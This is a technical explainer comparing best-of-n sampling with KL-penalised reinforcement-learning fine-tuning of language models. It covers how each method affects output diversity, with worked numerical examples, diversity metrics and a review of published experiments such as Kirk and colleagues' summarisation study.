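# Output diversity under best-of-n selection and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

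## What are the two methods, and how is output diversity measured?

A large language model writes by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers usually then optimise these answers against a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a numerical score meant to reflect what people prefer.

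There are two common ways to use the score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the language model's weights until high-scoring answers become likely on the first try. Both methods raise the average score, and both can make the answers more alike. This is a drawback when variety is useful, as in writing fiction, brainstorming or attempting a hard problem many times. The amount of variety lost depends on the method and on what counts as variety.

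*RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow." The prompt has several right answers and many wrong ones, and it is simple enough to illustrate both methods.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the training data are pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on answers from many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

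The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for each prompt and answer. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, training fits these numbers to the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

For every pair in the data, the algorithm adjusts the network to reduce −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), a quantity that shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a reward model for summaries on about 64,000 such pairs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name for the whole procedure when the reward comes from human comparisons.)

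Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. When two scores are close, the predicted preference is weak. If "blue" scores 1.2 and "red" scores 1.0, the model predicts that a judge would pick blue with probability σ(0.2), or about 55%.

### Best-of-n, step by step

Suppose that the reference model, meaning the language model before any optimisation against the reward, answers red 40% of the time, blue 30%, green 20% and violet 10%. Let the reward model score these answers 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6. (All these figures are invented.) With n = 4, one run might go as follows:

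1. The reference model draws four answers: red, blue, red, green.
2. The reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9.
3. The program returns blue and discards the rest.

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so the next request starts from the same probabilities. Lambert therefore classifies it as a sampling technique, not as training.

Best-of-n selection needs candidates that differ. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) used a watermarking scheme that produces the same text every time for a given prompt and random seed, so they had to restore some randomness to get different candidates to choose from.

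### Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty

The same four draws can instead drive a change in the weights. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, that is, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The average score of the four answers is 1.025. Blue lies 0.175 above it, each red 0.025 below, and green 0.125 below. These differences are the "advantages". For each answer, the algorithm computes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more probable, and takes a step in proportion to the advantage:

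change in weights ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(answer | prompt).

Blue becomes more likely, green less likely, and red very slightly less likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats over many prompts and often thousands of batches. Two widely used versions of this method are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO trains another network to estimate the expected score and limits how much one update can change the model. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, much as in this example.

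Left to itself, this process can drift into text that scores well only because the reward model is flawed, as Liu and colleagues warn. The standard safeguard is a frozen copy of the reference model and a penalty for moving away from it. The policy then maximises

r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the sum, over all answers, of the policy's probability for an answer times the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the reference model's. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

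Suppose that after some training the policy gives blue 80% of the time, red 15%, green 4% and violet 1%. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then 0.55 nats. With β = 0.05, the weight Kirk and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.03 points, while the average score has risen by 0.15, from 1.00 to 1.15. Because the gain is much larger than the penalty, training would continue to make blue more likely, even though a judge would hardly prefer it to red.

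Much recent work replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward, an automatic check such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Lambert notes that many developers who train this way drop the KL penalty. Findings about training with one kind of reward may therefore not hold for the other.

### Who pays what

Best-of-n generates and scores n outputs for every answer it delivers, whereas with reinforcement learning the developer trains the model once and it then generates one output per answer. Kirk and colleagues, who used n = 16, say that practitioners generally avoid best-of-n because of the computation it requires during use, though Lambert says that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products.

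Best-of-n generates n answers for every prompt, and several groups have looked for ways to avoid this extra computation. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) mentions work that trains a policy to reproduce the output of best-of-n in one draw. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler related method in which the developer generates many answers, keeps the top-scoring ones and trains the model to imitate them. For image generators, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares the two methods by estimating, for each published RL-trained model, the equivalent number of samples from the model before RL training.

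### Entropy, and diversity within and across prompts

Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, computed as −Σ p ln p over the possible outcomes. For the reference model's four colours it is 1.28 nats. It would be 0 if the model always answered blue, and 1.39 if all four colours were equally likely. Raising e to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, which here is about 3.6.

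Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, given the text so far. Sequence entropy is the entropy of its distribution over whole answers. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, sequence entropy equals the sum of the token entropies at each step, averaged over the answers the model might write. Recording token entropy takes little extra compute, since the network already computes the next-token distribution. Sequence entropy has to be estimated from samples because there are too many possible answers to list.

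Most studies of finished models compare samples rather than probabilities. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and distinguished two kinds of diversity, both of which can be calculated with any measure D of the variety in a set of texts. Per-prompt diversity is D for the 16 answers to one prompt, averaged over the prompts. Across-prompt diversity is D for a set containing one answer to each prompt. A model that always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but different replies to different prompts, has no per-prompt diversity and may have high across-prompt diversity. If it also opens every reply with the same sentence and closes with the same offer of help, its across-prompt diversity falls too.

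### The candidates and the answers delivered

Best-of-n involves two sets of answers, and confusing them spoils the comparison with a trained model. The n candidates are plain samples from the reference model, so they have all of its variety. The user sees one of them. To learn how varied best-of-n is in use, one has to run the whole procedure many times on the same prompt and collect the winners. In the rainbow example the two sets look like this:

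| Answer | Score | Share of candidates | Share of answers delivered (n = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1.2 | 30% | 76% |
| Red | 1.0 | 40% | 23% |
| Green | 0.9 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Violet | 0.6 | 10% | 0.01% |

Selection returns blue whenever at least one of the four draws is blue, which has probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The entropy falls from 1.28 nats among the candidates to 0.59 among the selected answers, or from about 3.6 effective answers to 1.8. Selection has narrowed the output considerably without changing the model's weights. The right-hand column is the one to compare with samples from a trained policy.

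Measuring per-prompt diversity takes many generations. Collecting sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts takes 8,000 generations from a trained model and 128,000 from best-of-16, which generates sixteen candidates for each answer it delivers. Across-prompt diversity needs only one delivered answer per prompt, and it is the only kind that Kirk and colleagues report for best-of-16. They compare per-prompt diversity only between the supervised and reinforcement-learning models.

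### Four ways to score a set of answers

Real answers are long and rarely identical, so researchers can't measure their diversity by counting repeats, as in the colour example. They use several other measures instead.

The oldest counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens (this n has nothing to do with the number of candidates). The plain "distinct" score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. Since longer texts repeat common words, the score falls with length. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed dividing by an expected count instead:

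EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T]).

Here U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items that T random draws from the vocabulary would yield. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a value near 1 means the wording is varied for the text's length, and a value near 0 means it is heavily repetitive. Liu and colleagues found that the adjusted score matches human judgements of diversity better than the plain score does.

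However, the adjustment is small when the vocabulary is large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, sixteen answers of 50 tokens give T = 800 and an expected count of 794, so the adjusted score is nearly the same as the plain score. Real prose also repeats "the" and "of" far sooner than random draws would. N-gram counts also ignore meaning, so "Blue", "I'd go with blue" and "The sky's own colour" would count as a varied set even though they give the same answer.

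Embedding distance compares answers by meaning. An encoder such as Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector, placing similar texts close together, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. Its weakness is that similarity depends on the encoder, which can place answers on one topic close together even when they disagree. For code, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, added an encoder built for code and also compared the structure of the programs directly.

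Researchers use natural language inference (NLI) to detect disagreement between answers. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probability that one entails the other and the probability that they contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the second probability from the first, average over all pairs in both orders, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 means that the answers all imply one another, 1 means that they are logically unrelated, and more than 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. These classifiers were trained on single sentences, so longer answers have to be split. Kirk and colleagues sample sentences from each answer, while Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position. A high score is also hard to interpret. On PRISM's contested questions, one of the trained models that Karouzos and colleagues tested still gave contradictory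 answers across samples, and they could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

The Vendi score expresses diversity as an effective number of distinct answers. To compute it, one builds a table of the similarities between all K answers, divides each entry by K, finds the table's eigenvalues, and raises e to their entropy. If sixteen answers form two groups of eight, with identical answers within each group and nothing in common between the groups, the two nonzero eigenvalues are both ½ and the score is 2. The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are the same, to K, when no two have anything in common. Karouzos and colleagues compute it from the same embeddings as the distance measure, and they point out that agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation.

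There is some dispute about how far to trust these measures. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 validation study by Tevet and Berant as showing that the first three align well with human judgements of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite the same study for the compatible point that automatic measures lag behind human judges. None of the four measures identifies what has been lost. For example, a score can show that answers to a political question have narrowed, but not whose view disappeared.

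### Where measurements go wrong

Answer length is the most common confounder, because training against a reward model tends to lengthen answers and length affects most diversity measures. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models. They suspected that measures designed for outputs of about a sentence did not work on longer ones, so they based their conclusions on summaries instead. Karouzos and colleagues found no systematic link between length and embedding distance across fifteen tasks. For example, two tasks with answers of about 140 words scored 0.13 and 0.26. This suggests that length does not distort comparisons between tasks, but it could still distort comparisons between models on the same task if one writes longer answers.

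Sampling temperature sharpens the next-token distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when above 1. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 reduces the entropy of the reference model's distribution over the four colours from 1.28 to 1.20 nats, without any training. Studies use different values. Kirk and colleagues sampled at 1 to measure diversity but drew their best-of-16 candidates at 0.7, which Verma and colleagues give as typical of deployed systems. When Karouzos and colleagues moved an untrained model from its recommended settings to the lower-temperature settings they used throughout their study, embedding distance fell by 11% on average and the n-gram score by 18%.

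Errors can also increase measured diversity. A model that gets a sum wrong in eight different ways looks more diverse than one that gets it right every time, but few people would want that kind of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute embedding distance twice, over all the answers and over the correct ones only. This is possible only where answers can be checked, which rules out stories and opinions. In their data, the share of the diversity loss that remained when only correct answers were counted ranged from under 10% on one programming test to 83% on a test of following instructions.

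Token entropy can be high when a model's answers all mean the same thing, and low when their meanings differ. A model that picks one of four colours with equal probability and then completes a fixed twenty-token sentence averages 0.07 nats of entropy per token. Another model might always answer blue but choose evenly between two interchangeable words at ten places in its twenty tokens. It averages 0.35 nats per token and can write 1,024 different sentences, all with the same meaning. Karouzos and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real models, where n-gram scores held steady or rose after training while embedding distance fell. Token entropy is even less informative for best-of-n, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model's token entropy at any given point in a text therefore stays the same, however narrow the range of selected answers. Since best-of-n has no equivalent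 to a drop in token entropy during reinforcement learning, a fair comparison of the two methods has to look at whole answers.

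## How does each method change the distribution of outputs in theory?

Both methods reweight the reference model's distribution over whole answers, and each reweighting has an exact formula. For best-of-n, the formula gives the distribution of answers the user receives, whereas for reinforcement learning it gives the distribution that would maximise the training objective, which a real training run may not reach.

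### The probability that best-of-n returns an answer

Fix a prompt and order the possible answers by score. For a given answer, let F be the share of reference-model samples that score at most as high as it does, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower. All n candidates score no higher than this answer with probability F^n, and all of them score strictly lower with probability (F⁻)^n. The answer wins when the first of these events happens without the second, so

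P(best-of-n returns the answer) = F^n − (F⁻)^n.

In the rainbow example, blue has F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.7, so the formula gives the 76% in the earlier table. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula assuming that no two answers have the same score. If several answers tie, the formula gives the total probability of the tied group. A random choice among the tied candidates then divides that total among the answers in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model.

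The answer's own reference probability is p = F − F⁻, and a difference of two nth powers factorises:

F^n − (F⁻)^n = p × [F^(n−1) + F^(n−2) F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1)].

The bracket holds n terms, each at most 1, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was. A quicker argument is that selection can only return an answer the reference model has drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once in n attempts is at most np.

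*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) splits the bracket into two factors. The first, F^(n−1), shrinks exponentially with n for poor answers. The second is a correction between 1 and n. It equals 1 for the worst answer, which best-of-n returns only if all n draws produce it, and is close to n for a good answer that is individually rare.

Any particular long answer nearly always has a low probability, so best-of-n multiplies that probability by approximately nF^(n−1). With n = 16, an answer at the top becomes 16 times as likely, while an answer at the median becomes about 1/2,000 as likely. Only answers above roughly the 83rd percentile become more likely.

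### How far selection can move from the reference model

Averaging the logarithm of the multiplier nF^(n−1) over the winning answers gives

KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Many papers quoted the expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Even if selection returns the better one every time, the divergence from the reference model is only log 2 = 0.69 nats, whereas the expression grows without limit as n increases.

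*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that shows why the bound can be loose. One can generate the n scores by drawing n random numbers from a smooth distribution and applying the same increasing function to each. For the random numbers themselves, the divergence between the largest of n and a single draw is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, and it reduces it when the function merges different inputs, as it must when there are only finitely many answers. This proof also covers tied scores and infinite sets of answers.

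The expression is almost exact for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a reference probability above δ, the true divergence lies within 2n(n − 1)δ of the expression. For n = 16, the gap is below 0.01 nats if every answer has a probability below 1 in 48,000, a condition most paragraphs easily meet. Short factual answers don't meet it, and for "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues found that the expression was already loose at n of about 20.

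### The optimum of KL-penalised training

Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective favours variety, so the policy with the highest average reward always gives the top-scoring answer, or one of them if several tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would remain true even with perfect exploration and a flawless reward.

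With the penalty, the problem is to choose probabilities π that maximise the average of r minus β times the KL divergence, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one answer and setting the result to zero gives

r − β (log(π/π_ref) + 1) + λ = 0,

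where λ is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. Solving for π gives

π*(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In their view the penalty explains why this kind of training can keep the reference model's fluency and diversity.

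How much diversity survives depends on β. For two answers the constant Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

When the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the predicted odds that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂. The optimal policy's probability ratio of y₁ to y₂ is therefore the reference model's ratio times those odds raised to the power 1/β. In the rainbow example, a judge prefers blue to red 55% of the time. At β = 0.05, raising the odds of 55/45 to the twentieth power gives a factor of about 55. Multiplying the reference model's ratio by this factor shows that the optimal policy answers blue about 41 times as often as red.

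Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning has no equivalent to the n-fold limit on how much best-of-n can raise an answer's probability. Suppose that one answer in a million scores 1 and all the others score 0. Best-of-16 returns that answer at most 16 times in a million. The optimal fine-tuned model at β = 0.05 multiplies its weight relative to the other answers by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and so returns it 99.8% of the time, even if its score is wrong.

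### Rank and reward size

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or widening the gaps near the top doesn't change which answers are selected. The training optimum also depends on the size of the gaps, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores.

Best-of-16 stays within 1.84 nats of the reference model on every prompt, whereas RL fine-tuning with a single β can move the policy a long way on prompts where the scores are widely spread and hardly at all on prompts where they are close together.

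Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, place both methods in one family. Each multiplies the reference probability by an increasing function of the score r. For training, the function is exp(r/β). For best-of-n, it is proportional to F^(n−1) when each answer is rare, where F is the answer's percentile. Sessa and colleagues show that the two distributions coincide if training replaces r with log F and sets β = 1/(n − 1). Then exp(r/β) becomes F^(n−1), and a small correction term makes the match exact even when answers aren't rare. This transformed reward is much more sensitive at the bottom than at the top. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 points, and moving it from the median to the top adds 0.7.

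Gui and colleagues also show that, for a given KL divergence from the reference model, the distribution that wins most often against that model is the training optimum for another transformed reward, the percentile F. Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, which is less than one percentage point below this optimum, and the gap is largest at n = 2. This is why Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially equivalent" to RLHF after a monotone transformation of the reward. However, two distributions with similar win rates and divergences can favour different answers. In a three-answer example, Beirami and colleagues found that the trade-off curves of best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum were very close, although the distributions themselves could be very different.

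*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes that, with the untransformed reward, best-of-n is not the optimum of the usual objective, although the two become equivalent for very long strings under simplifying assumptions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the long-sequence analysis to sources with memory, in which earlier tokens affect later ones. In this limit, however, n has to grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Best-of-n would need tens of thousands of candidates to move 0.1 nats per token away from the base model over a 100-token answer.

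Mroueh bounds the distance between the two distributions for finite n, but the bound contains a constant that grows exponentially as β shrinks. With n = 16, β = 0.06 and scores spread over 1.1 points, the bound is hundreds of millions of nats, so it is useless in this case.

"Soft" best-of-n changes the selection rule instead of the reward. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the top one. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) shows that the resulting distribution converges to the KL-penalised optimum as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a variant called Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of candidates is itself random, and finds numerically that its KL divergence is almost the same as the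 optimum's at equal reward.

### A worked example

Take a prompt with five possible answers, A to E. All the figures are invented.

| | Reward | Reference | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Training optimum, β = 0.06 | Training optimum, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40% | 2.6% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| B | 0.5 | 30% | 27.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| C | 1.0 | 15% | 34.0% | 17.5% | 22.1% | 1.0% |
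| D | 1.1 | 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% | 77.9% | 99.0% |
| E | 0.2 | 5% | 1.5% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mean reward | | 0.420 | 0.859 | 1.076 | 1.078 | 1.099 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.59 | 1.70 | 1.68 | 2.24 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.39 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The best-of-16 entry for D follows from F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.9, which give a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81.5%. This is about eight times D's reference probability, well below the sixteenfold limit. At β = 0.06, the ratio of C's probability to D's is (0.15/0.10) × exp(−0.1/0.06) = 0.28, which matches 22.1% divided by 77.9%.

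Best-of-16 and the training optimum at β = 0.06 have almost the same mean reward and are about equally varied, with entropies that differ by only 0.01 nats. The training optimum has very slightly higher reward and lower KL divergence, because no distribution can have a higher mean reward than the optimum at the same divergence.

At β = 0.02, the training optimum has almost no variety left. Best-of-n would need about 44 candidates to lose as much variety, which would add 28 generations to every answer, whereas lowering β adds none. Compute therefore limits how narrow best-of-n becomes in practice, but there is no similar limit on lowering β.

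The near-tie in entropy depends on these particular scores. Suppose D scores 1.01 instead of 1.1, barely better than C. Best-of-16 still returns D 81.5% of the time, and its entropy stays at 0.52, because the order of the scores hasn't changed. The training optimum at β = 0.06 now gives C 56% and D 44%, with an entropy of 0.69. The mean rewards are again almost equal, at 1.003 and 1.004. Here the ideal trained policy's outputs are more varied than those of best-of-16, because the training optimum depends on how close the two answers' scores are.

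### From KL divergence to entropy

A simple identity connects the two quantities in the table. Writing out the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

entropy of π = average surprise of π's answers under the reference model − KL(π ‖ reference),

where the surprise of an answer is minus the logarithm of its reference probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states an equivalent version as a lemma. For best-of-16 in the table, the terms are 2.22 − 1.70 = 0.52.

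Selection can even raise entropy. In this example, the reference model's most likely answer, A, is also the worst, so light selection moves probability towards rarer answers. The average surprise rises by more than the KL divergence subtracts, so best-of-2 has an entropy of 1.46 nats, compared with 1.39 for the reference model.

For long answers, the identity implies that best-of-16 usually removes only a small part of the sequence entropy. Suppose answers are 200 tokens long and average 0.5 nats of entropy per token, or 100 nats in total. If the reward is unrelated to an answer's probability, the winners have the same average log-probability under the reference model as ordinary samples. The identity's first term then stays at 100 nats and its second is at most 1.84, so at least 98 nats remain.

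The argument fails when the reward favours short or probable answers, because the first term then falls too. Total surprise varies between samples, partly because length does. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 nats, and the reward model always scores less surprising answers higher, the best of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so average surprise falls by about 26 nats. A reward that favours long answers has the opposite effect and can raise sequence entropy.

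Outputs can lose much of their variety in meaning even when entropy falls only slightly. Suppose the reference model's solutions to a problem have 100 nats of entropy, of which log 6 = 1.79 nats come from an equal choice among six approaches and the rest from wording. If the reward model scores every answer that uses one particular approach above all other answers, best-of-16 returns that approach 95% of the time, while sequence entropy falls by less than 2 nats. The bound on KL divergence therefore preserves variety in wording much better than variety in approach.

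### Does the objective define a narrow target?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examine the policy that a perfect optimiser would produce. They call a distribution multimodal if it gives high probability to all high-reward answers. They argue that, under common settings, the optimal policy has a single peak and so isn't multimodal in this sense. Mode collapse would then be the correct solution to the stated problem rather than a failure of the algorithm.

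The optimum under a KL penalty gives every answer a nonzero probability, but that probability can be very small. In the last column of the table, A has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes in a corollary that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer's probability is nonzero. The corollary is true and consistent with the table, since it doesn't rule out probabilities this small.

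GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio formula to analyze three situations, and we can ask what best-of-n would do in each.

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy at β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this value of β as commonly used. If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, a difference of 0.1 means that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. Learned reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so this situation is typical.

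Under best-of-n, the size of the difference in reward between two answers doesn't affect how often each is returned. What matters is how probable the two answers are under the reference model and how much probability lies between them in the ranking. Selection therefore tends to preserve both of two nearly tied answers when each is rare, but removes the worse one when they are common. For example, if the two best answers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance, best-of-16 returns each about 1.6% of the time, in a ratio of 1.015 to 1. If they are the only possible answers and are equally likely, it returns the better one 65,535 times as often.

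Real texts fall into groups, such as two ways of telling a story, whose scores overlap. Suppose that two groups are equally common, that scores within each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the groups' average scores are 0.1 apart. The winner of best-of-16 comes from the better group about 54% of the time. The training optimum at β = 0.05 would choose that group 88% of the time, but it would also reach a far higher average score. At a β of about 0.57, where its average score matches that of best-of-16, the optimum also chooses the better group about 54% of the time. The extreme factors that GX-Chen and colleagues report come from very small values of β, which push the optimum much further than any practical n would push best-of-n.

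**Equal rewards.** Most training with verifiable rewards gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0. The exponential factor for two correct answers is therefore 1, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model, whatever β is. If the reference model writes one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a single peak, because a correct but rare answer stays rare.

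Best-of-n with random tie-breaking also keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, and it returns a correct answer whenever at least one candidate is correct. With a reward of 0 or 1, the two methods produce the same family of distributions. If the reference model is right 20% of the time, best-of-16 is right 97% of the time and has the same distribution as the training optimum at β ≈ 0.20. Any imbalance among correct answers comes from the reference model, and neither method increases it.

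**Unequal rewards and unequal reference probabilities.** Here β decides between a common answer with a lower reward and a rare one with a higher reward. The two are equally likely under the optimum when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β × [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the two peaks had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the higher-reward peak becomes the more likely one when β falls below about 0.132, and in the simulation the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10. In best-of-n, increasing the number of candidates can cause the same switch. In the worked example, D overtakes C at n = 4 under best-of-n and when β falls below 0.25 under training. If D scored only 1.01, best-of-n would still switch at n = 4, but β would have to fall below 0.025.

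GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible model can match a target with many peaks under either direction of the KL penalty. Many accounts of mode collapse blame the usual direction, which measures the divergence from the policy to the reference model. Textbooks call this form "mode-seeking" and the reverse "mass-covering", but GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition applies to model families too simple to match the target. Swapping the direction changes the formula for the optimum, but outputs with equal rewards still keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

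### When training misses its target

At equal reward, the ideal versions of the two methods can produce about equally varied outputs, and with correct-or-incorrect rewards their output distributions can be identical. If trained models' outputs turn out much less varied than best-of-n's at the same reward, training must have ended somewhere other than the optimum.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a verifiable reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, in most cases 1, which the model had favoured before training. The optimum would have kept the original ratio between the two numbers, so these runs lost more diversity than it would have, unless the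 model almost never wrote 2 to begin with. Any run that settled on 2 failed to reach the optimum even in that case, because the optimum never reverses the reference model's preference between equally rewarded answers.

One possible cause is that the model can't represent the target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this with bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before it, and a reward of 1 for valid strings and 0 for the rest. At β = 0.02, training reached 99.6% validity on average over eight base models, but entropy fell to 0.23. The total variation distance from the broad target distribution (0 means identical, 1 means no overlap) was 0.70, although another bigram policy could have come as close as 0.36. That policy would have produced more invalid strings, and with a small β the objective penalises invalid strings far more heavily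 than lost variety. Large language models are far more flexible than bigram models, so this effect may be much weaker in them. Another possible cause is the policy-gradient updates, which use only answers sampled from the current policy.

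## What do direct comparisons of the two methods find?

The most direct test of whether training reduces variety more than selection does is to compare the outputs of both methods using the same starting model and reward model. Kirk and colleagues ran this test on text (ICLR 2024). Few later studies seem to have repeated the test, so theirs remains the main evidence even though its models are now old.

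### The summarisation experiment

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, to imitate human-written summaries of about 120,000 Reddit posts. This supervised model was the reference model for both methods. For best-of-16, they drew sixteen summaries at temperature 0.7 and kept the one with the highest score from a reward model. For reinforcement learning, they ran PPO with β = 0.05 against the same reward model, updating only the last fifth of the network's layers. They tried five learning rates and kept the one that gave the highest reward. The main run levelled off after about 250 steps of 256 summaries each.

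GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each summary with a human-written one. Best-of-16 won most often, followed by PPO and then the supervised model. The order was the same on news articles, which none of the models had been trained on. On this task, then, PPO did not produce better summaries than best-of-16 in return for any diversity it lost.

PPO's per-prompt diversity was far below the supervised model's, both in n-grams and in embedding distance. Its diversity across prompts was only slightly lower. Best-of-16 matched or exceeded the supervised model across prompts on both measures. The models did not differ meaningfully on the NLI measure.

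Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain PPO's loss of diversity across prompts. If high-scoring summaries were all alike, best-of-16 would have picked similar ones too. This reasoning is sound, but the two methods also differed in how hard they optimised. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats from the distribution it samples from. Kirk and colleagues plot the KL divergence of their PPO run on a scale that reaches 15, so the trained policy probably moved several times as far. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of optimisation from the effect of the amount.

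### The missing per-prompt figure

PPO's largest loss was in per-prompt diversity, for which Kirk and colleagues give no best-of-n score. The table in their appendix, which covers a second set of experiments, has the same gap. For these experiments they used OPT, an older family of open models, in five sizes, and drew 64 candidates instead of 16. The scores for the smallest and largest models, averaged over three ways of splitting the data, were:

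| | 125M: supervised | 125M: PPO | 125M: best-of-64 | 6.7B: supervised | 6.7B: PPO | 6.7B: best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt, n-grams (EAD) | 0.81 | 0.15 | – | 0.79 | 0.07 | – |
| Per-prompt, embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.15 | – | 0.45 | 0.06 | – |
| Per-prompt, NLI | 0.26 | −1.08 | – | 0.06 | −1.54 | – |
| Across prompts, n-grams (EAD) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
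| Across prompts, embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Across prompts, NLI | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

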